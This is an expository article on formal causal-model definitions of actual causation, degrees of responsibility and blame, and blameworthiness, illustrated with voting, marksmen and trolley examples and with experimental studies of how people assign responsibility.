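# Formal Definitions of Intention, Blameworthiness and Moral Responsibility in Causal Models

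## Causal models and actual causes

Formal theories of responsibility define mathematically when an agent caused an outcome, how far the agent is to blame for it, and whether the agent intended it. After a serious harm, a court has to decide who caused it, what they could have foreseen, and what they were trying to do. An engineer who investigates a crash also needs to know the cause, and a machine that picks its own actions would need some way to compute all of this before it acts. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) wants a definition that people can apply to the decisions of AI systems and that programmers can build into the way those systems decide.

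Questions about causation are hard to settle in ordinary language because lawyers and philosophers define a cause with phrases like "sufficient condition" and then disagree about what counts as sufficient. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues that a mathematical definition leaves far less room for such disagreement, because one first writes down a causal model of the situation and then works out the answer from it. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each in terms of the others.

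The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal models in work that appeared between 1995 and 2000. In 2001 Pearl and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, used them to define what it is for one particular event to cause another. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, built degrees of responsibility and blame on that definition. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees took a different route: Braham and van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), analysed responsibility for the results of joint action with game theory. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, went back to causal models and added blameworthiness and intention. (Kleiman-Weiner, a cognitive scientist, had earlier helped to define intention with influence diagrams, which are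 graphs of decisions and utilities.)

### Variables, equations and interventions

A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. An agent at a switchboard can pull a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the agent should do, but the mechanics are simple, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner capture them with three variables. A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. O1 is 1 if the five die, and O2 is 1 if the man on the side track dies. Two equations connect them:

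O1 = 1 − A

O2 = A

The value of A depends on a background variable, set outside the model, that stands for whatever makes the agent pull or not pull. Background variables are called "exogenous", and variables with equations are called "endogenous". The background variable's value determines the values of all the other variables. If the agent does not pull, then A = 0, O1 = 1 and O2 = 0, so five people die and one lives. A causal model together with the values of its background variables is called a causal setting. Researchers mostly use models without feedback, so that they can solve the equations one after another and get a single answer.

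Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, so O2 = A means that the lever determines the man's fate, not the reverse. The direction matters for an intervention, which sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides its equation. If an intervention sets A to 1, the equations give O1 = 0 and O2 = 1. If it instead sets O2 to 1, as if the man had died of a heart attack while the agent stood still, A and O1 don't change, so the lever stays where it was and the five still die.

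Halpern argues that defining causation with a causal model is not circular, because the equations express only what would follow from an intervention, and people agree about that in most examples. The definition must still determine which event caused which on a particular occasion.

The modeller's choices affect the verdict. If a model of Sam's lung cancer leaves out smoking, smoking cannot be a cause of it in that model. Two closely related models of the same event can even give opposite verdicts, and the definition contains no rule for choosing between them. Halpern counts this as an advantage because it turns a dispute over the word "cause" into a dispute over which model better describes the world, a kind of dispute lawyers have all the time. That seems fair, but it means the definition cannot settle a case when the parties disagree about the model.

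### Where the but-for test fails

Courts commonly test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. In a causal model, this test requires one intervention. Suppose the agent pulled the lever, so that A = 1 and O2 = 1. Setting A to 0 changes O2 to 0, which means the man would have lived. Pulling the lever is therefore a but-for cause of his death.

Now suppose that Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy is waiting with a rock of his own, and he would have thrown it and hit the bottle if Suzy had not. Let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters:

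BT = 1 − ST

BS = ST ∨ BT

The sign ∨ means "or", so BS is 1 if at least one of the two throws. Suzy throws, so ST = 1, BT = 0 and BS = 1. The but-for test sets ST to 0. Billy's equation then gives BT = 1 and the bottle still shatters, so Suzy's throw fails the test. Billy did not throw, so the model contains no but-for cause of the shattering, although most people would say Suzy's throw caused it. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, in which one event causes the outcome and thereby prevents another that would have caused it.

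### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl's remedy is to keep the but-for test but to run it while holding some other facts fixed. The simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let X stand for one variable or several, x for its actual value, and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a causal setting if three conditions hold:

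- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables such that, with W kept at its actual values w, changing X to some other value x′ makes φ false. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, where M is the model, u gives the background values, and the square brackets contain the interventions.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test, so every single event that passes that test is also an actual cause.

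Suzy's throw satisfies AC1 because ST = 1 and BS = 1. For AC2, W contains only BT, which is actually 0 because Billy didn't throw. If ST is set to 0 and BT is held at 0, overriding the equation that would have made Billy throw, then BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0 and the bottle doesn't shatter, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because ST = 1 is a single event, with no smaller part that could satisfy AC1 and AC2. Without AC3, a compound event such as dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause of the shattering. Billy's not throwing isn't an actual cause, because the bottle still shatters if BT is set to 1.

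Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, concede that holding a fact about Billy's throw fixed looks ad hoc at first, and defend it with the example of a loan application. The applicant's gender affects the decision through salary and also through a prejudice about who repays loans. To isolate the effect through salary, one keeps the applicant's perceived reliability at its actual value and varies gender. They read AC2 as a generalisation of this ordinary practice, in which a cause is a but-for cause when some true fact about the situation is held fixed.

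The 2015 version of the definition requires that any variable held fixed keep its actual value. Halpern and Pearl's 2001 and 2005 versions also let other variables be set to values they never had, within limits that proved hard to get right. In one counterexample, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own gun, killing a prisoner. Under the 2001 version, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because we may suppose that B fired and C did not. The 2015 version rules out that supposition, so only C's act is a cause.

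What counts as a cause still depends heavily on which variables the model includes. Suppose that in Suzy's story Billy throws too, but Suzy's rock gets there first. With only ST, BT and BS in the model, the children's roles are identical, since both threw and either throw was enough to break the bottle. Halpern adds SH (Suzy's rock hits) and BH (Billy's rock hits the intact bottle), where BH is 1 only if Billy throws and SH is 0. If we keep BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, no rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. No such argument makes Billy's throw a cause, because SH is in fact 1 and the bottle breaks whatever he does.

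If lightning and an arsonist's match both strike a dry forest, and either is enough to burn it down, their roles are symmetric and the fire is overdetermined. Under the modified definition, neither event is a cause by itself, because the other, kept at its actual value, would still start the fire without it. The two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one in this sense.

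The definition also gives some verdicts that seem wrong to most people. Suppose Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee. Assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and will make Bodyguard look good. Victim survives. By AC2 the antidote is a cause of the survival, because Victim would die if the poison stayed in the cup and the antidote were removed. Yet without Bodyguard there would have been no poison. This story has the same equations as Suzy's, with "antidote" in place of Suzy's throw, "no poison" in place of Billy's and "survival" in place of the shattering. No definition that uses only the equations and actual values can therefore tell the two stories apart. Halpern responds by adding information about which events are normal, so the verdict no longer depends on the causal model alone.

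Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is right, and thinks the most one can do is show that it is useful. Researchers keep proposing rival definitions and counterexamples, though according to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) the Halpern-Pearl definitions remain the most influential. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say one could use another counterfactual definition without changing the rest of their framework.

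### What the agent believed

Someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that she had no reason to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses this case to show that a person can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. To handle such cases, a formal theory must include the agent's beliefs as well as the facts.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish uncertainty about the background values from uncertainty about the equations. For example, a doctor may not know whether a patient has high blood pressure, and may also not know what a drug does to people with high blood pressure. An epistemic state represents both kinds of uncertainty with a set K of causal settings that the agent considers possible and a probability distribution Pr over them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a utility function u, which measures how much the agent values each complete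 outcome, because their definitions of blameworthiness and intention depend on the agent's preferences. Beckers leaves utilities out.

In the switchboard example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that the lever works and 10% sure that it is disconnected. K then contains one setting with the equations O1 = 1 − A and O2 = A, and another where O1 = 1 and O2 = 0 whatever the agent does. The probability of killing the man is 0.9 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if the agent does nothing. The equations are deterministic, so all the uncertainty is in the distribution over settings.

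The probability distribution need not represent the agent's actual beliefs. A driver who has had several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor may never have read a drug's warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not want to excuse either of them, so they allow the distribution to represent the beliefs the person should have had. Chockler and Halpern report that legal theories have variously used what the agent believed beforehand, should have believed beforehand, or believes afterwards. The choice can change a doctor's blame from none to a great deal, but the mathematics does not determine which beliefs to use, and in court that is left to the lawyers.

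Whether an action caused an outcome depends on what actually happened, whereas blameworthiness, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define it, depends only on beliefs held before the act. They therefore expect a machine deciding what to do to rely mostly on blameworthiness, since it cannot yet know what its action will cause.

### Control, cause and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually place two conditions on moral responsibility for an action. The agent must have had enough control over the action and been suitably aware of what it involved. Responsibility for an outcome commonly adds a causal condition. Beckers combines the three in a schema, which holds that an agent who performs an act is responsible for an outcome if the agent had control over the act, the act caused the outcome, and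 the agent believed that some other act would have let it avoid being responsible. Beckers points out that the schema is circular because the last condition uses the word "responsible". Each theory therefore has to restate that condition without the word, for example as a belief that another act would not have led to the outcome, or as the weaker belief that another act would not have caused it.

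In the 2009 draft of *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees set slightly different conditions for responsibility: an autonomous choice, a causal contribution to the outcome and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They warn that these conditions overlap, because on their account conduct can be a causal factor only if the person had some alternative.

Control is the least developed part of the formal work. Philosophers have long tied it to free will and to whether anyone could have acted otherwise in a deterministic world. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set that debate aside and assume that agents always have choices. Beckers assumes that current AI systems have control whenever their programs run correctly. These assumptions make the definitions usable, but they stipulate an answer to a question that many philosophers consider central.

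Philosophers distinguish several things an agent might have to know or believe to be blameworthy. Suppose John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, which throws Mary to the floor. Blaming him might require that he knew what he was doing, knew what made it wrong, foresaw that someone could get hurt, and believed he could have left the button alone. An epistemic state can represent beliefs about consequences and alternatives well, but it has no obvious place for the belief that an act is wrong, as distinct from the belief that it will hurt Mary. Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires the agent to believe the act is wrong.

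### "Responsible", "to blame" and "intended"

In everyday speech, "responsibility" can mean an obligation, as when a country has a responsibility to help an ally. A captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, whether or not the captain caused it. A faulty wire is responsible for a fire if it caused the fire, and a person is morally responsible if they are open to praise or blame. Legal usage differs again. Chockler and Halpern observe that if Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together and Billy is broke, the American doctrine of joint and several liability lets the owner recover the full $100 from Suzy, whatever share of responsibility a formula would give her. Their "degree of responsibility" is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how close an act came to making the difference to the outcome. It deliberately leaves out intentions and the agent's alternatives,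 and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, though people often use "to blame" and "responsible" as synonyms. In their example, a child who pokes at a gun's trigger and kills his father is responsible for the death but not to blame, because he had no idea what could happen. Their "degree of blame" is the expected degree of responsibility given an epistemic state. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's "degree of blameworthiness" instead measures how much an act raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, reduced if the alternative was costly. Neither measures financial responsibility, which *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, distinguishes from moral blame. The study cites a finding that people hold both developers and users responsible for harm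 done by machines but expect developers to pay more.

"Intended" has a narrower meaning in formal definitions than in everyday use. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes attribution by culpability, which requires a voluntary choice and actual knowledge of the facts, from attribution by negligence, which requires only that the agent caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention requires more than knowledge. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer the act to an alternative. Someone who pulls the trolley lever to save the five knows that the man on the side track will die, but does not intend his death, because the reason to pull would remain even if he were going to die anyway. The person does intend to save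 the five, because there would be no reason to pull if they were going to survive anyway.

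## A unanimous vote and degrees of responsibility

A committee of eleven chooses Mr B over Mr G. If the vote is 6–5, each of B's six supporters could have changed the result alone, so each of their votes is a but-for cause of B's victory. If the vote is 11–0, nobody could have changed the result alone, so no vote is a but-for cause. Chockler and Halpern count every vote for B as a cause in both elections, but they think a voter in the unanimous one bears less responsibility for the result, and they define a degree of responsibility to measure the difference.

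### Counting the changes

The number depends on how far the actual situation is from one in which the act would have been decisive, or "pivotal", as psychologists say. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that would have to take different values before the outcome depended on the act. If the act is a cause of the outcome, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

and if it is not a cause, the degree is 0. A but-for cause needs no changes, so k = 0 and the degree is 1.

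In the 11–0 election, any one voter could have defeated B by switching if five of the other ten had voted for G, because B would then have been winning only 6–5. Four would not have been enough, so k = 5 and the voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 9–2 election, three of the other eight B supporters would have to switch, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/4. The two people who voted for G did not cause B's victory, so their degree of responsibility is 0.

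| Vote | Changes needed (k) | Degree of responsibility of each supporter | Total over all supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2¼ |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1⅚ |

The 2001 definition of causation allows only imaginary changes after which the outcome would still occur if the act stayed the same.

The formula also applies beyond people, and Chockler and Halpern use it to check computer programs. If a program has to satisfy a certain condition at least once, and it does so in three different states, each state has degree of responsibility 1/3. The program can lose any two of these states and still meet the requirement. If a component has degree 1, losing it alone is enough to violate the requirement.

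Degrees of responsibility are easy to calculate for votes because the voters are interchangeable. In an arbitrary model, the calculation requires searching sets of variables for the smallest set of changes that makes the outcome depend on the cause. Even when every variable has only two values, this is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Chockler and Halpern prove that when variables can have more than two values, the problem belongs to a class that most computer scientists believe is harder still. A machine that used the formula in a large model would probably have to approximate the degree of responsibility.

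### Ten marksmen

Ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and none of the men know which rifle has the bullet. The man with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the others have 0. It seems wrong to blame only him, since all ten do the same thing with the same information.

The degree of blame handles this by averaging over what the agent considered possible. For each causal setting in the agent's epistemic state, one works out the degree of responsibility that the act would have there, multiplies it by the setting's probability, and adds up the results:

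degree of blame = Σ dr(M, u) · Pr(M, u)

Here dr(M, u) is the act's degree of responsibility in the setting (M, u). Each marksman considers ten settings possible, one for each rifle that might hold the live bullet. His degree of responsibility is 1 in the setting where his own rifle holds it and 0 in the other nine, so his degree of blame is 1/10. If he were wrongly certain that his rifle held a blank, his degree of blame would be 0 even though he fired the fatal shot. If he were wrongly certain that it held the live bullet, his degree of blame would be 1 even though he killed nobody.

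The degrees of responsibility that are averaged to give a degree of blame may also lie between 0 and 1. Suppose Suzy, about to throw her rock, thinks four things equally likely: the bottle is already broken, Billy's rock will hit at the same moment as hers, hers will hit first, or Billy will not throw. Her degrees of responsibility in the four settings are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8.

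But the average loses some information. If all ten rifles hold live bullets, any one bullet is enough to kill, and the marksmen know this, then nine other shots would have to be removed before any one shot became decisive. Each man's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/10, and so is his degree of blame. The measure gives the same number to a man who takes a one-in-ten chance of being the only killer and to a man who knows that he will be one of ten, though it is far from obvious that they are equally to blame.

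The degree of blame also depends on when one takes the average. In an example Chockler and Halpern adapt from the statistician Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his corn, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs Glenn $300. Before anyone knows whether Glenn will fall ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has a cold, the chance that he would have escaped it without the spray is one in three, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the corresponding damage is $100. A machine choosing whether to spray could use only the first calculation. The second is the relevant one in court, because the law lets Glenn sue only after he falls ill.

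### The measure under the later definition

Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the 2001 definition, which allows us to suppose that other people voted differently. Halpern's modified 2015 definition does not allow this, so under it no single voter in the 11–0 election is a cause of the result. Any six voters together are a cause, because B would have lost 5–6 if all six had switched, and five switches would not have been enough.

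The natural translation divides 1 by the number of events in the smallest cause that includes the act. This gives 1/6 for the unanimous vote, 1/4 for a 9–2 vote (where any four supporters form a cause) and 1 for a 6–5 vote, as before.

The two measures differ in other cases. Suppose C shoots the prisoner and the gun that A loaded for B goes unused. The original measure gives A a degree of responsibility of 1/3, because two changes make the loading decisive (B fires and C does not). The translated measure gives A 0, which is surely better.

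The translation also settles a case that Chockler and Halpern left open, in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's. They give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1 if we allow a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if we rule it out because Billy never misses. The modified definition holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle, so Suzy's degree is 1.

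### Shares that do not add up, and shares that shrink

In the last column of the table, the six supporters in the 6–5 vote have a total of six units of responsibility. This may look like a mistake, because if responsibility is shared, each supporter should have a sixth of a unit.

Chockler and Halpern do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility among people, though. If it takes two rocks to break a bottle and Suzy and Billy throw one each, both have degree 1, because either could have saved the bottle by not throwing. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) find support for this in the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who holds that several people can be fully responsible for the same outcome, where "fully" means "without reduction", not "solely". They add that courts do not shorten a murder sentence merely because there were several murderers.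 Rescaling the degrees to sum to one would also defeat the measure's purpose, because the voters would get 1/6, 1/9 and 1/11, which reflect only how many people voted for B.

Something does go missing, as Chockler and Halpern admit. A person who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election and a person on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have degree 1, yet the second can fairly point out that ninety-nine others voted the same way. They suggest that the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a group's total among its members, might separate the two cases. Their formula also ignores the size of contributions, so they propose putting weights on the variables. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load alone would have brought it down. Unweighted, each has 1/2, and with weights they have 9/10 and 1/10. (In their own version the porch can bear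 999 pounds, but then both loads were necessary and both people have degree 1 with or without weights.)

The more serious objection is that responsibility shrinks as the number of wrongdoers grows. Lagnado and colleagues describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a drunken barrister who was aiming a shotgun at them. Each of the three wounds would have killed him. Each marksman's shot would be decisive only without the other two, so each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/3. The barrister gets 1 because his aiming the gun was a but-for cause of his own death. With a hundred marksmen, each would get 1/100. If the shooters had been murderers, each could have reduced his own responsibility by recruiting more of them. American tort law rejects this kind of reduction, and Chockler and Halpern quote the principle that a defendant's responsibility "does not decrease just because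 another wrongdoer" also caused the injury.

They answer that they are measuring how critical an act was, and a redundant shot is less critical. That seems right, but it means the degree is not a measure of guilt, because the law does not reduce a shooter's responsibility when the shot was redundant. A larger group does not by itself lower the degree. If a job needs every member of a group, each member has degree 1 however large the group is. The same holds for each bystander when a crowd watches an attack that any one of them could have stopped, though people in that position are known to feel less responsible as the crowd grows.

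### Counting triangles

Chockler and Halpern offered no data on how people judge such cases. Gerstenberg and Lagnado ran the first test in *Spreading the blame* (2010). Sixty-nine people each played ten rounds of a game with three computer players. In each round, they had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated figure. They then saw all four answers and whether the team had won, and rated from 0 to 10 how responsible each player was for the result.

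The experimenters assigned each person to one of three rules. Under the first, the team lost if the players' errors totaled more than 6. Under the second, it lost if the least accurate player was off by more than 2. Under the third, it won only if at least one player had the exact answer.

Suppose the second rule applies and the players are off by 4, 1, 2 and 3. The first and last players both failed, so neither could have saved the round alone, and a but-for model gives everyone 0. Chockler and Halpern's formula, multiplied by ten to fit the scale, gives 5 to each of the two who failed and 0 to the others. A third model, which sets responsibility equal to the size of the error, gives 4, 1, 2 and 3.

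The formula predicted people's ratings best. Gerstenberg and Lagnado correlated each model's predictions with each person's forty ratings, and the median correlation was 0.61 for the formula, 0.46 for the but-for model and 0.42 for the matching model. The formula was the best fit for 52 of the 69 people, and the matching model was the best fit for the other 17. That is a respectable result for a formula with no adjustable parameters. Still, people gave more blame for larger errors even when the size of the error made no difference to the team.

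One could try to capture this by counting changes in points of error rather than players. A teammate who missed by 5 would then need more changes than one who missed by 3. Lagnado and colleagues point out that the choice of unit changes the predicted shares, and the formula has no rule for choosing one.

### Substitutes and complements

The triangle game left open a simpler explanation, that people split a fixed amount of blame equally among the players who failed. Under the second rule, both this explanation and the formula give each of these players less responsibility for the loss when more players fail. In *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) designed teams for which the two explanations make different predictions.

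In their first experiment, 83 students in Jerusalem read about four chefs on a television show. Chefs A and B each make a starter, C makes the main course and D makes the dessert. The team wins if at least one starter, the main course and the dessert are all good. A and B are therefore substitutes, while A and C are complements. If all four chefs fail, C's and D's dishes must change from bad to good before A's dish decides the outcome, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If only B succeeds, B's dish must also change from good to bad, and A's degree falls to 1/4. If only C succeeds, only D's dish must change, and A's degree rises to 1/2. Splitting responsibility equally among the chefs who fail would give A the same share in the last two cases, since three chefs fail in both.

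On a seven-point scale, A's average blame was 5.55 when everyone failed, 4.46 when B succeeded and 5.43 when C succeeded. A's blame therefore depended on who succeeded, which the formula predicts and equal splitting does not. But the formula also predicts that C's success would increase A's blame, and it did not.

The second experiment used the same structure with 61 students in London, but in a different game, in which players had to click on a moving dot. Ratings of A's blame, now from 0 to 10, followed the same pattern. They were 5.75 when everyone failed, 3.69 when B succeeded and 6.00 when C succeeded, though the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 was not reliable. When C and D both succeeded, so that A alone could have saved the team, A's blame rose to 6.95.

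These results also bear on the choice between definitions of causation. When B has succeeded, A's failure is not part of any cause of the loss under the modified definition, because the team would have won if only C and D had done better. The translated measure therefore gives A a responsibility of 0, whereas Chockler and Halpern's original measure gives 1/4. The students' ratings were well above 0. Their blame may have been partly for A's failure at A's own task, but the modified definition still fits people's judgments of teams less well, even though it gives the better result for the unused gun.

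Another result counted against both versions. When all four players failed, each needed two changes to become decisive, yet people blamed C and D more than A and B. Zultan and colleagues noticed that A can become decisive in only one way, through success by C and D, while D can do so in two, through C together with either A or B. They therefore replaced the shortest path with a combination of all the paths. If the paths need n₁, n₂ and so on changes, then

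N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …)

and responsibility is 1/(N + 1). For D there are two paths of two changes, so N = 1 and the share is 1/2. A still gets 1/3.

They tested this on a new team, which won if D succeeded together with either C or both A and B. When everyone fails, the original formula gives C and D 1/2 each. The new formula gives D 0.6 because D also has a second, longer path to a win. Forty Americans rated blame on a 21-point scale and gave D 19.25, C 15.35 and A 13.00, in the order that the new formula predicts. But C's blame fell to 11.87 when B succeeded, though both formulas leave C's share unchanged.

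### Importance beforehand

Counting paths could not solve the bystander problem, because every bystander is already decisive. Lagnado and colleagues suggested that people also consider how important someone seemed before anyone acted, which they call "criticality". A lone witness, unlike one in a crowd, knows that everything depends on them. In the simplest version, a player has criticality 1 if the team cannot win without them, and 1/n if they are one of n players and any one of the n would be enough.

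Forty people recruited online looked at teams in the dot-clicking game. They first rated how critical player A was and then, given the results, how responsible A was. The simple rule matched the criticality ratings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. The comparisons between teams in the second part varied criticality and closeness to being decisive separately.

People's responsibility ratings depended on both how critical A was and how close A was to being decisive. In one set of teams, A was equally critical throughout, and A's rating was 48 when A was two changes away from being decisive, 58 when A was one change away, and 82 and 90 in two cases where A was decisive. In another set, A was one change away from being decisive in two teams, and people gave A 66 in the team where A was more critical and 25 in the other.

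The most awkward result for the original formula came from teams in which all four players failed. If the team needed one success, A was decisive, so the formula gives A a responsibility of 1. If it needed all four, the other three players would have had to succeed for A to be decisive, so the formula gives A 1/4. But people held A more responsible when the team needed all four successes.

Across all the teams, the formula alone correlated 0.77 with average responsibility. A weighted sum of the formula and criticality correlated 0.90, but it had the advantage of weights fitted to the same data. The experiment was a weak test of the formula's fractions, because a model that combined criticality with a plain but-for test reached 0.89. The evidence for the fractions comes from the teams with equal criticality, in which people distinguished between players who were one change away and players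 who were two changes away.

### What a vote reveals about the voter

When a Republican votes for a Democratic policy, observers learn something about that person that they would not learn from a Democrat's vote. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021), Langenhoff, Wiegmann, Halpern and colleagues proposed that such inferences about character add to responsibility. They measured these inferences by asking how surprising a vote was, and causal role by asking how important the vote was.

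In their first experiment, 40 people rated the importance of one member's vote in each of 27 five-person committees. The committees differed in party membership, in how members voted and in how many votes a policy needed. The number of changes alone predicted importance well (a correlation of 0.88), and adding the number of people who voted the same way raised the correlation to 0.92. People rated a decisive vote about 22 points more important when it was the only one needed than when the policy needed all five, which confirms the worry about the 1–0 and 100–99 elections.

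The second experiment asked 208 people for 250 judgments of responsibility across 170 committees. The predictions of a model that combined surprise with the two causal factors correlated 0.77 with the average judgments. The correlation was 0.76 without surprise and 0.29 with surprise alone. Surprise improved predictions of individual judgments, but the causal factors contributed most of the predictive power in these cases, which had a political theme but little moral content. People also assigned more responsibility for votes that helped pass a policy than for votes that helped block one, which none of the models had predicted.

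Langenhoff and colleagues expected character to matter more in moral cases. In their third experiment, some committees voted to set all government documents in Arial, and others voted to bring corporal punishment back to schools. They analysed answers from 236 people and estimated that a decisive vote would receive 38 more points of responsibility than a vote with no influence when the issue was the font, but only 9 more when it was corporal punishment, with a margin of error that included zero. When they asked instead how wrong the vote for corporal punishment was, its influence made no difference.

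This shows that causal role can matter less in a moral case. The experimenters did not measure surprise this time, so we cannot tell whether character matters more instead. The average rating was also higher for corporal punishment (78 against 66), which left less room for differences.

In the fourth experiment, 50 people made all the ratings themselves, for 24 policies that ranged from harmless to very bad. Importance had about eight times as much weight as surprise in judgments of responsibility. In judgments of wrongness, surprise had a large weight and importance almost none. Langenhoff and colleagues report that the badness of the policy did not shift the weights for responsibility as they had predicted. Their own regression gives surprise slightly more weight for the worse policies, but the effect is small. They suspect the wording mattered, because the third experiment asked who was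 responsible for corporal punishment in schools, while the fourth asked who was responsible for a policy passing, which sounds more like a question about causes. So character fairly clearly dominates judgments of wrongness, but it is much less clear how far it affects judgments of moral responsibility.

### Replaceable carpenters

People also care about who else could have done the job. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, described a village where a ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. All three help and the ship gets built, but the village has three other carpenters and only one other tailor. If replacement i would have been available with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding at least one is

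replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If there is one spare tailor, who is free half the time, the probability that a replacement is available is 0.5. With three spare carpenters, each independently free half the time, it is 0.875. Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people will hold someone less responsible the more replaceable that person is.

They ran three experiments with 100 people in each. Half of the participants judged villagers who could be replaced by other villagers, and half judged gears in a machine that could be replaced by spares of the same colour. The first experiment varied the number of replacements from none to three. Responsibility ratings fell with each replacement, most sharply with the first, and the model's correlation with average ratings was 0.99 for villagers and 0.96 for gears. In the second, the replacements also differed in how busy or brittle they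 were. A villager with four readily available replacements was rated 63 out of 100, compared with 70 when all four were busy. The third varied how available the actual contributor had been, which had no clear effect on ratings of villagers. The effects were small, and about a third of the participants in the first experiment rated every contribution alike, regardless of replacements. The pattern was much the same for gears, so it probably concerns causal importance more than anything moral.

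Whether Chockler and Halpern's formula agrees with these judgments depends on the model. If the model contains only whether each carpenter was available, the actual carpenter is decisive only once every available spare is made unavailable, so responsibility falls as spares are added. If the model also contains whether each spare stepped in, we can hold fixed that none did, and the carpenter has degree of responsibility 1 however many spares there were. This choice resembles the one about Billy's rock. To match people's judgments of the village, a modeller would have to leave out a fact that the modified definition needs to handle preemption.

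### Ranks and amounts

The formula is best at ranking people within one group whose members have the same aim. It correctly predicts that people will seem more responsible the closer they came to deciding the result, and it explains why a teammate's success can lower one person's blame and raise another's. It is less reliable at predicting how much responsibility people assign. Players in the equal-criticality comparison received ratings of about 48, 58 and between 82 and 90 out of 100, where the formula gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1. People seem to assign considerable responsibility just for taking part or failing at one's own task, and then adjust it for importance, the size of the error, character and the availability of substitutes.

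Langenhoff and colleagues varied what people voted for, but none of these experiments compared intended outcomes with unintended ones, or varied what the agents would have lost by acting differently. The formula leaves out both factors, so a voter who was bribed, a voter who was threatened and a voter who misread the ballot all have degree of responsibility 1/6 in an 11–0 election.

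## A fatal rescue and degrees of blameworthiness

Bob can save Tom's life only by giving up his own. He does nothing, and Tom dies. Bob's inaction is a but-for cause of the death, so his degree of responsibility is 1. Because he knew exactly what would happen, his degree of blame is also 1. Yet most people wouldn't blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the case to argue that blame depends partly on how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to do better, and their definition of degree of blameworthiness takes that sacrifice into account.

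### Probability, cost and the weight N

The calculation starts by comparing what the agent did, a, with one alternative, a′. For a bad outcome φ, let

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if the agent does a) − Pr(φ if the agent does a′))

To find each probability, one intervenes to set the action variable in every causal setting the agent considers possible, then adds up the probabilities of the settings in which φ follows. If the alternative was no safer, δ is 0. For Bob, δ is 1 because Tom was certain to die without the rescue and certain to live with it.

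*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the degree of blameworthiness, δ, as the expected value of an actual-causation quantity. This description fits the degree of blame better, since the formula for δ contains no test for actual causes. When all ten marksmen know that all ten rifles are loaded, each has a degree of blame of 1/10, but each marksman's δ is 0 because the prisoner would die even if that marksman did not fire.

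To measure the cost of an act, the modeller picks out "action-cost variables", which describe the act's burden, such as danger, effort, time or emotional upheaval. The cost, c(a), is the expected loss of utility when only these variables take the values they would have under the act. In Bob's case the only such variable is whether Bob dies. Tom's survival is a benefit of the rescue but does not reduce its cost.

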